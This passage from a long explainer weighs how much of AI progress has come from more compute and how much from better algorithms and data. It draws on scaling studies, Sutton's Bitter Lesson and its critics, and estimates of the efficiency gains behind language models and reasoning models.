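On hard random graphs, neither new hardware nor new algorithms would be likely to make much larger patterns solvable. If each additional pattern vertex multiplies the work by about 3.5, as estimated earlier, a computer 20 times faster can handle only two more vertices, and so can an algorithm 20 times faster. Having both would add four or five. The two gains would add up almost exactly if the researchers measured the largest solvable pattern instead of the number of solved instances.

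## When does more compute change which algorithm is better?

More compute can reverse which of two algorithms is better when their compute requirements grow at different rates. An algorithm with high fixed overhead but slowly growing requirements is worse when little compute is available and becomes better as the amount increases. The best-studied recent case is language model training. By one estimate, switching from an older type of neural network to a newer one cut the necessary compute about eightfold in very small training runs, but several hundredfold at the scale of the largest runs of 2023.

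### A crossover in numbers

Suppose method A takes n^3 steps for an input of size n, and method B takes 1,000 × n^2. The table shows the largest input each can handle.

| Steps available | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 464 | 316 |
| 10^9 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^12 | 10,000 | about 31,600 |
| 10^15 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Both methods take a billion steps at size 1,000, which is the crossover point. A is the better choice for a programmer who can run only 10^8 steps, and B is better for one who can run 10^12.

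The crossover comes at a much larger input size when the growth rates are close together. If A took n^2.5 steps instead of n^3, B would overtake it only at size one million, where both would take 10^15 steps. Small errors in a measured growth rate can therefore shift a predicted crossover by several orders of magnitude.

For an input of fixed size, more compute can instead make the cruder method good enough. With 5,000 items, A takes 125 billion steps and B takes 25 billion. At 10^8 steps a second, A takes about 21 minutes and B about four, so B is worth the extra effort. On a machine 1,000 times faster, A finishes in 1.25 seconds and B in 0.25 seconds, and most users would choose whichever program is simpler to write and check.

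Some algorithms become faster than their rivals only on inputs larger than any real one. This seems to be true of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices. A method that takes 10^20 × n^2 steps is faster than an n^3 method only when n exceeds 10^20. At that size both need 10^60 steps, which would take a machine that does 10^18 steps a second more than 10^34 years.

### The hardware lottery

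Step counts treat all steps as equal, but a chip may do one kind of step far faster than another. GPUs, for example, are better suited to database joins than to backtracking. Hardware can therefore determine which ideas researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the title phrase to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

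Her main example is the neural network, a program made of layers of simple units. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable weights. Most of the parts of today's networks existed by the end of the 1980s. Researchers had several times invented backpropagation, which works out how to change each weight to reduce the network's error. They had also built convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image. Most researchers took about three more decades to accept deep networks, those with many layers, as promising.

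Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. Standard processors then executed one instruction after another and moved intermediate results to and from memory. Multiplying large tables of numbers soon used up their memory bandwidth. GPUs, built for video games, could do many multiplications at once. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with four GPUs.

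That comparison shows how badly ordinary processors suited neural networks, but it doesn't show that hardware alone caused the delay. Researchers in the 1980s also lacked large sets of labelled images and some of the training techniques that came later. Neural networks eventually succeeded, so we know the idea was good. It is harder to judge an idea that still lacks suitable hardware. Hooker mentions capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition whose operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. Poor results from such a design could be due to the chip as much as the idea.

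### What AlexNet owed to its hardware

The turning point for neural networks was AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

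The network had 60 million weights, and training took five to six days on two GPUs sold for gaming. On hardware a tenth as fast, one run would have taken about two months, leaving little time to try different designs. Each GPU had only three gigabytes of memory, so the team split the network between the two.

Data mattered too. The training set had 1.2 million labelled images, while most earlier sets had tens of thousands. A network with 60 million weights could have memorised a small set without learning anything that applied to new images.

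Convolution and backpropagation were old, but the team combined them with newer techniques. The network's units used a simpler function, which let a small test network learn about six times faster. Another technique, dropout, switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that the network can't rely on any single unit. Dropout reduced memorisation but roughly doubled the number of training steps, so a team with less compute might have rejected it.

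The winning entry also used compute more crudely, by averaging the predictions of seven networks. One network had an error rate of about 18%, still far lower than the runner-up's. The contributions of hardware, data and technique are hard to separate, because the large network needed the GPUs to train it, and the data and dropout to stop it from memorising the training images.

### The compute-equivalent gain

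Researchers often compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 10^18 FLOP to reach some level and the new one needs 10^17, the gain is 10.

Performance here usually means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. A loss of 5.3 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.5% on average (using the geometric mean), and a loss of 4.4 means about 1.2%. Loss cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect model could not predict every word a person writes.

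Most estimates assume that a method's gain is the same at every scale. Suppose instead that the part of the loss above the minimum falls as a power of compute, C, but at a different rate for each method:

old method: a × C^(−α)

new method: b × C^(−β)

Let f(C) be the gain when the old method uses compute C. The new method must then reach the same loss with C / f(C), so

a × C^(−α) = b × (C / f(C))^(−β).

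Solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at any compute budget. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute, and the old method is better below C = (b/a)^(1/(β − α)), where the formula gives a gain of less than one. This crossover depends heavily on the difference between the exponents.

### Removing one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether algorithmic gains in language models depend on scale. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to find out where that gain came from.

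The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much performance drops. They used a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable weights). A Transformer is a type of network introduced in 2017 that compares each token directly with earlier ones. The table shows how much compute each change saved in reaching a loss of 5.3.

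| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adjusting weights with the AdamW method instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Encoding token positions as rotations instead of adding wave patterns | 1.44 |
| Using the SwiGLU function inside the network instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Using a simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 |
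| Changing how the size of the weight adjustments falls during training | under 1.05 |

Together, these improvements help less than their separate results suggest. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer, which reversed four improvements at once. Multiplying the separate gains would make the modern version 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The researchers compare reversing a single improvement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts no longer fit it, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

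They then compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older design it replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. At a loss of 5.3, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. The team did not test three other changes, but published estimates put the gains at about 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 times for better data, and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

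### How the gap grew with scale

The team next trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. All the models used the same web text and the same tokens, and the team tuned the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) separately for each type of network. It then fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each type reached at each level of compute, fixing the minimum possible loss at 1.9.

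| Network | Loss above the minimum | Reduction from 10 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) | 14% |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) | 19% |

The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so their relative efficiency changes little with scale. The LSTM improves more slowly, so the modern Transformer's advantage over it grew from 7.9-fold at a loss 3.4 above the minimum (a total loss of 5.3) to 29-fold at 2.5 above the minimum.

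Putting the LSTM and modern Transformer values into the formula gives a gain of about 0.00024 × C^0.28, so each hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 3.6. The curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP. On budgets smaller than that, the LSTM would have been the better choice, if the fitted curves still hold there. (The published exponents are rounded, so results from the formula differ slightly from the study's own.)

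The study counts only operations, which leaves out another advantage of the Transformer. An LSTM has to finish one token before starting the next, while a Transformer can process a whole training passage at once, so the gap in training time on a GPU would probably be larger than the gap in FLOP.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other change whose gain grew with scale was a new way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more.

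In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a model trained with ten times more compute should have about 5.4 times as many parameters and train on 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022, a DeepMind team tested different combinations of model size and training tokens, and used the results to train a model named Chinchilla. For the same tenfold increase in compute, the formula that Gundlach and colleagues take from this work increases parameters about 2.8-fold and tokens about 3.5-fold.

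The two rules give similar models at around 10^20 FLOP and increasingly different ones above that. By the study's formula, the gain from switching is about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 46 at 10^25. These figures are calculated rather than measured in new training runs, and they assume that the Chinchilla team correctly described how loss depends on model size and data.

### Reconstructing the total

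Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023. The table shows how they account for the gains since 2012. The shares are calculated with logarithms because the factors multiply.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Switching to Chinchilla's rule | 3.7 | 16% |
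| Improvements with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The full reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 the team set out to explain. The rest could come from better data, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation.

These figures come from the latest version of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives a total of 6,930, with close to 90% from scale-dependent changes. The revision halved the total but hardly changed the share.

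The total also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. If an LSTM uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fitted curves imply that a retro Transformer could match it with about 230 times less compute. If the Transformer uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times more to match it, because the Transformer reaches a lower loss with that much compute, and the gap is wider at lower losses. The study's total appears to hold the Transformer's compute fixed, since its factors of 352 and 3.7 multiply to about 1,300.

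A developer with a small budget would have seen much less progress. The paper estimates that better algorithms gave only about a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware from a decade of doubling every two years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), which draws on the earlier version of the paper, puts the gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, and 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

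Measured algorithmic progress can continue after developers stop inventing new algorithms. Suppose they keep training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because each larger run widens the gap. The growth rate is zero when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, since the model stays twice as efficient at every scale. Both rates are correct, but only the second describes what a developer who already uses Transformers would gain.

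### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest runs in the study used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so reaching 1.3 × 10^22 means extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's newsletter objects to this extrapolation and adds that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. The LSTM curve must be extended even further, because an LSTM that matched the 2023 Transformer would need nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the study.

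The paper tests how much this matters by making the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger. If the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. The curves fit the measured points closely, so ordinary statistical error is much smaller than 25%. The greater risk is that a different setup would have produced different curves. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every variation, so the 88% share is more reliable than the total of 3,360.

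The result also depends on a single LSTM design with one layer. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers, which did worse at every size. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. All the runs used passages of only 128 tokens, so they provide little evidence about how the two types compare on long documents.

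A dispute over diffusion language models shows how much tuning can matter. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Diffusion models instead learn to fill in tokens hidden at random places in a text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) trained both types repeatedly on a limited amount of text. The autoregressive models did better at first, but the diffusion models kept improving with more passes and overtook them beyond a certain amount of compute.

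*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traced most of this advantage to randomly hiding tokens, which works like dropout. Autoregressive models trained with dropout and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) matched or beat the diffusion models. The crossover was therefore partly due to how the researchers had trained the autoregressive models. Nobody has shown the same for LSTMs, and in the Gundlach study's check, dropout worsened a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5.

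The study could also underestimate the share of gains that depend on scale. It did not test mixture-of-experts designs and assumed a gain of about two from them at every scale. Forethought cites two other papers that estimate gains of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

### When worse data becomes better

The study's experiments also left out improvements in training data. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured these improvements by combining public model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better model designs gave 3.7, judged by scores on fairly easy test questions. Patel and Han caution that small models may benefit most from clean data, because low-quality text uses up their limited capacity.

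Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto found direct evidence for this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Developers usually filter web text before training, and one standard procedure keeps only about 2% of it. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often with many passes over the same text.

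The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute and the best results with the most compute. For most of the filters, a model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely to reach the point where unfiltered text was better, however long it trained. Models with 330 million or more parameters did reach it, and larger models got there after fewer training steps. A filter helps a small model by removing distractions, but it also removes information, and a large model that has already read the filtered text many times has little left to learn from it.

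Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order. These made the smallest models worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without them. The exception was when scrambled documents outnumbered normal text by eight to one, and even then the model's loss was still falling when training ended. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris", which seems to be enough for a larger model to learn something.

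*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), an earlier study of models trained on images and captions, found a similar reversal. A popular filter that kept the best 10% of the data helped models trained with little compute but hurt those trained with a lot, which saw each remaining example dozens of times.

The crossover for filtering web text at full scale is still beyond the compute of current training runs. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples and estimated that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would beat text filtered with RefinedWeb, a widely used filter, from about 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's figures. They extrapolated from samples of at most ten billion tokens, and a better filter than the ones they tested could raise the compute needed to reach the crossover.

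## Has AI progress come from scale or from new ideas?

AI progress has come from both scale and new ideas, and the two are hard to separate because many of the most successful ideas were ways of using more compute. Better algorithms and data account for between 5% and about 60% of the improvement in language models, depending on the method of counting. Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress seems to come from better training data, which is not clearly either scale or a new idea.

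### What the two words cover

"Scale" can mean cheaper hardware or more spending. "Ideas" can mean a new concept such as the Transformer, a small technical improvement, better training data, or engineering that reduces the time chips sit idle.

At the rates given earlier, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The other factors are easier to see when someone repeats an old result more cheaply. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight GPUs, for $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests how much each factor might have contributed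 to this 600-fold saving.

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering for the particular hardware | 2.5 |

Byrnes offered this as a quick plausibility check and did not test the individual factors. Spending doesn't appear in the table because the goal stayed the same. Developers of leading models kept raising their goals, so spending contributed much more to their progress.

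The table doesn't include a new concept either, since GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Byrnes thinks the Transformer made a huge difference, but that later changes to the core learning algorithm have probably reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, under 1.5 for five smaller changes together, and 2 for tricks that published studies left out.

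He also lists two kinds of progress that such factors capture poorly. Some inventions let models read much longer texts without running out of memory. Others, such as training on human feedback and giving models tools, add abilities that can't be described well as savings in compute.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). In it, the computer scientist Richard Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods able to use ever more compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

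In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, a program did the same in Go by combining search with learning from games it played against itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did far more calculation beat methods built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

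Sutton argues that researchers work as if the available compute were constant. Adding human knowledge to a program usually helps over the few years of a typical project. Over a longer period, compute becomes much cheaper, but the added knowledge has made the program too complicated to take full advantage of it. Once compute passes some crossover point, the knowledge-based method falls behind methods that rely less on human knowledge.

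Changes in relative prices support the same conclusion. People can improve a program by working on it themselves or by using more computing. In the 1980s, computing was so expensive that people had to do most of the work. They wrote explicit rules, an approach called symbolic AI, and often got the best results available at the time. Suppose $100 of expert time and $100 of computing were equally useful then. If the price of computing fell a millionfold, the same amount of computing would cost a hundredth of a cent, while the expert's time would still cost $100.

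Real-world data also contain so many rare cases that each further improvement takes several times more effort than the last. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes Cyc, a project that began writing down common sense as formal rules in 1984. Cyc now has more than 25 million rules, but such rules still work poorly for subjects with many exceptions.

Sutton's claim is about which ideas last, and is compatible with a large role for research. The two methods he singles out, search and learning, are themselves ideas. People often cite his essay in support of ever larger neural networks, but most neural network designs of the 1980s also failed to benefit from scale.

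Sutton told Nature in 2025 that the "bitter lesson" still applies and that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part to today's AI "is probably a mistake". In an interview with IBM that year (*Human-level intelligence is closer than you think*, in Japanese), he also said that more computing power is useful but is not the core of intelligence, and that human-level AI still needs breakthroughs.

In July 2026, Sutton repeated the lesson at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to the Chinese news report *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton* (Hu, 2026). He wants an AI system to discover the patterns in its world from its own actions, observations and rewards. In his proposed design, OaK, the system sets itself smaller problems and learns skills for solving them. Sutton said that nobody can build OaK yet and that general AI may take another five, ten or even 20 years. He recently co-founded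 a company to pursue this approach, so he now has a commercial interest in the argument.

### What the critics say is missing

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's 2019 essay that successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. For example, a person had to decide that convolutional networks should apply the same weights to every part of an image, though Sutton presents these networks as a victory for learning. Without that decision, a network would have to learn what a cat looks like separately for each part of the image.

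Both sides can cite chess as evidence. According to Scientific American, Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. Critics of Sutton's essay count the tree as symbolic AI, but search is also one of his two general methods.

In another example from the article, the computer scientist Jiayuan Mao built a system that answers questions about the positions of objects in a picture. A neural network recognises the objects, and a symbolic program works out how they relate. Mao says that a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many. With a hundredth as many, it still reaches 92%. Sutton accepts in his essay that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so the result doesn't refute his argument. A better test would be whether the advantage lasts on harder tasks as data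 and compute grow.

Many researchers expect scale to fall short without an addition like this. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought a large amount of symbolic AI would be needed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for combining the two.

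The survey measures opinion, and those who think something is missing disagree about what it is. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has called the combined approach "incompatible" with the way such networks learn. Sutton wants systems that keep learning from experience, and he objects to the symbolic part for the same reason he objected to hand-written chess knowledge.

### Dividing the gains between compute and algorithms

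The estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, along with each model's number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D. They then fitted equations of roughly this form, where t is the year of publication:

loss = A × e^(−at) / N^α + B × e^(−bt) / D^β

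The exponents α and β measure how much a larger model or dataset reduces the loss, and a and b measure how much the loss falls each year when size stays the same. Dividing a by α and b by β converts the yearly improvement into an equivalent increase in model and dataset size. By this measure, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

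The factor of 22,000 comes from extending a trend of this kind from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, doubling about every six months. Multiplying the two factors gives a 22-billion-fold increase in "effective compute". Algorithms contributed 4.3 of its 10.3 orders of magnitude, or 42%. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth in compute at seven orders of magnitude instead of six, which would lower the algorithms' share to 38%.

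Statistical uncertainty alone makes this share much less precise than it looks. If compute doubles every six months and better algorithms halve the compute required every T months, the algorithms' share is 6 / (6 + T). That share ranges from 30% to 57% across the confidence interval for T.

Ho and colleagues also calculated the split by comparing pairs of well-known models and estimating how much each factor contributed to the improvement in predicting text. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. Unlike in the SAT experiment, the split therefore doesn't depend on which upgrade is counted first.

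| Older model | Newer model | Larger models and datasets | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Simple recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

Across the comparisons, scaling accounts for 60% to 95% of the gain and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The second method attributes less of the gain to algorithms partly because it divides up the improvement in prediction instead of the growth in effective compute. Algorithms also had only a year to improve between the 2018 Transformer and GPT-2, while OpenAI could make its model much larger immediately.

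In both calculations, algorithmic quality depends only on the date, so the Transformer's effect isn't estimated separately. In another version of the equation, which includes a separate factor for the Transformer, the estimated gain is 7.2-fold (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to about two years of average algorithmic progress.

A simpler way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a target level of performance and track how much compute it takes to reach it. Epoch AI found that the pace measured this way can also vary about tenfold, depending on the target. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to matter little, but early methods might never reach a hard target, in which case algorithms seem to explain nearly everything.

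Fitting an equation to all the models averages over many targets. But *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this method needs a lot of data, which is scarce, and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they never saw a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, between any two models in their data. Developers also tended to introduce larger models and better methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. If some methods help more at larger scale, as the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers suggests, part of the gain depends on both scale and method.

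### Whitfill's criticism

The equation treats all developers in a given year as if they had equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better algorithms than others, and that developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work.

This can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the equation attributes part of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a developer whose algorithms already put it in the lead may see no need to collect more data. In that case, the equation underestimates the effect of data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

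Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The equation gave 16.5% a year when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress may be too high. Their fit gives about 0.04 for β, the exponent that relates loss to the amount of data, but experiments that keep the algorithms fixed give about 0.37. To halve the part of the loss that depends on data, a developer needs 6.5 times more data if β is 0.37 and 34 million times more if it is 0.04. The lower exponent therefore makes the same yearly improvement look equivalent to a much larger increase in data. Whitfill's first estimate is that Ho and colleagues' rate is about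 nine times too high.

A rate nine times lower, if it applied to the whole estimate, would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold and the algorithms' share to about 7%. Those figures seem too low, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from LSTMs to modern Transformers even in very small training runs.

Selection may also not be the main reason for the low exponent. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation leaves out the minimum possible loss, and this omission alone makes the loss seem to fall more slowly as data increase. The omission would also make the yearly improvement look smaller, so the two errors could largely cancel. Ho and colleagues report that including the minimum hardly changes their result. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure "very much a first-pass argument" and recommends experiments in which researchers assign the algorithms and compute themselves.

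### How fast is training becoming more efficient?

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, compared several later estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls in a 2026 review for Epoch AI's newsletter. He accepts that Whitfill's objection is potentially devastating. Most of the estimates are between threefold and 20-fold a year, with error ranges that stretch from 1.1 to 300. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 figure, his estimate includes improvements made after a model's initial training on text.

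If training compute grows fivefold a year, better algorithms and data account for a best guess of 59% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, or 30% and 71% at the ends of Ho's range. The balance has therefore shifted since 2024 mainly because the estimate of efficiency gains rose, and that estimate is still very uncertain.

A direct comparison gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Ho calculates that this implies a gain of two to five times a year.

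Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes doubts this, because seven years at that rate would make training 16,000 times more efficient. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40% before its engineers bring it back to 60%. They might count this as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but it only restores the old efficiency, and the growth in compute already includes the added chips. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and Amodei may know of unpublished gains.

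If training efficiency had grown tenfold each year, it would have increased a million times between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Designs changed little in that time, and Ho doubts that the differences could explain such a large gain. Scale-dependent methods can account for some of it, since their advantage grows as developers spend more. But Ho also writes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that appear only at larger scale cannot explain that improvement, and he considers better data a more likely cause.

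### How much of the progress is better data?

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that improvements in training data account for most algorithmic progress. He compares two families of open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. Their designs and training methods are nearly identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of artificially generated maths problems, computer code and multiple-choice questions. This material resembles the tests that developers use to compare models.

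Millidge also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell. The companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and show how they would answer them. Millidge says he has no detailed evidence for his overall claim and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute.

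Patel and Han ran a test of this kind in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, the small-scale study that found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model designs between 2019 and 2025. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two thirds of these gains. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Some of the benefit of better data therefore disappears when the model is also better, or vice versa.

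Patel and Han also think their measure undervalues research on model design. Much of that research aimed to make large training runs possible at all, for example by preventing sudden failures that can ruin them. A method that helps only by keeping large models stable shows no gain in a small experiment.

The older statistics are weak evidence that data played an important role. In Ho and colleagues' comparison of the 2012 network with GPT-3, nearly all of the 19% attributed to algorithms came from needing less data. This could reflect better data or better use of the same data, and the study cannot distinguish the two. Ho adds in the 2026 review that small changes to the calculation sometimes moved most of the gain from data to model size.

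Some data gains also depend on compute that the usual figures leave out. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. This saves compute for anyone who already has the large model, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train that model. The same problem arises when a large model writes training text for a smaller one.

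Expert-written data don't fit neatly with either side of the dispute. Millidge compares them to the expert systems of the 1980s, except that specialists now supply examples of their reasoning instead of rules. Sutton's essay says human knowledge of this kind should lose in the long run, but large-scale learning makes it useful. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton and his co-founder also reject synthetic data, which they consider "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

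### Reasoning models as a test

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in 2024. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. To train one, a developer can give a language model problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

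The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so it usually has something to learn from. If its chance is one in a million, all 64 attempts will almost certainly fail. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because earlier training had made them good enough to earn some reward. Ho likewise thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

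Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the change to reasoning models helped about as much as using ten times more compute in the initial training. But reasoning models cost much more to run. Their scores typically rise by a similar amount each time the number of tokens they write doubles, so part of the gain comes from using more compute to answer questions, not from training.

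Reasoning models contradict the view that larger training runs on more text were all that mattered, since that view implied the next big gain would come from a larger model. They fit Sutton's essay better, because it predicts success for general methods that learn from their own attempts and search for answers. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his more recent version of the argument. He says an ordinary language model can produce new ideas but cannot tell which are good, whereas a system that checks its results, for example by running a program or verifying a proof, can make real discoveries.

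People who expected progress to require a symbolic component can point out that the programs checking the model's answers are symbolic. But the model reasons in ordinary text, and nobody wrote rules for its steps. The improvement is also evidence against any prediction that language models had stopped getting better at maths and programming, but it is weaker evidence about tasks with no clear way to check the answer.

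Data also contributed. Developers pay for practice environments, including detailed copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, where a model can try tasks and get a score. Millidge therefore calls reinforcement learning both an algorithmic and a data breakthrough.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

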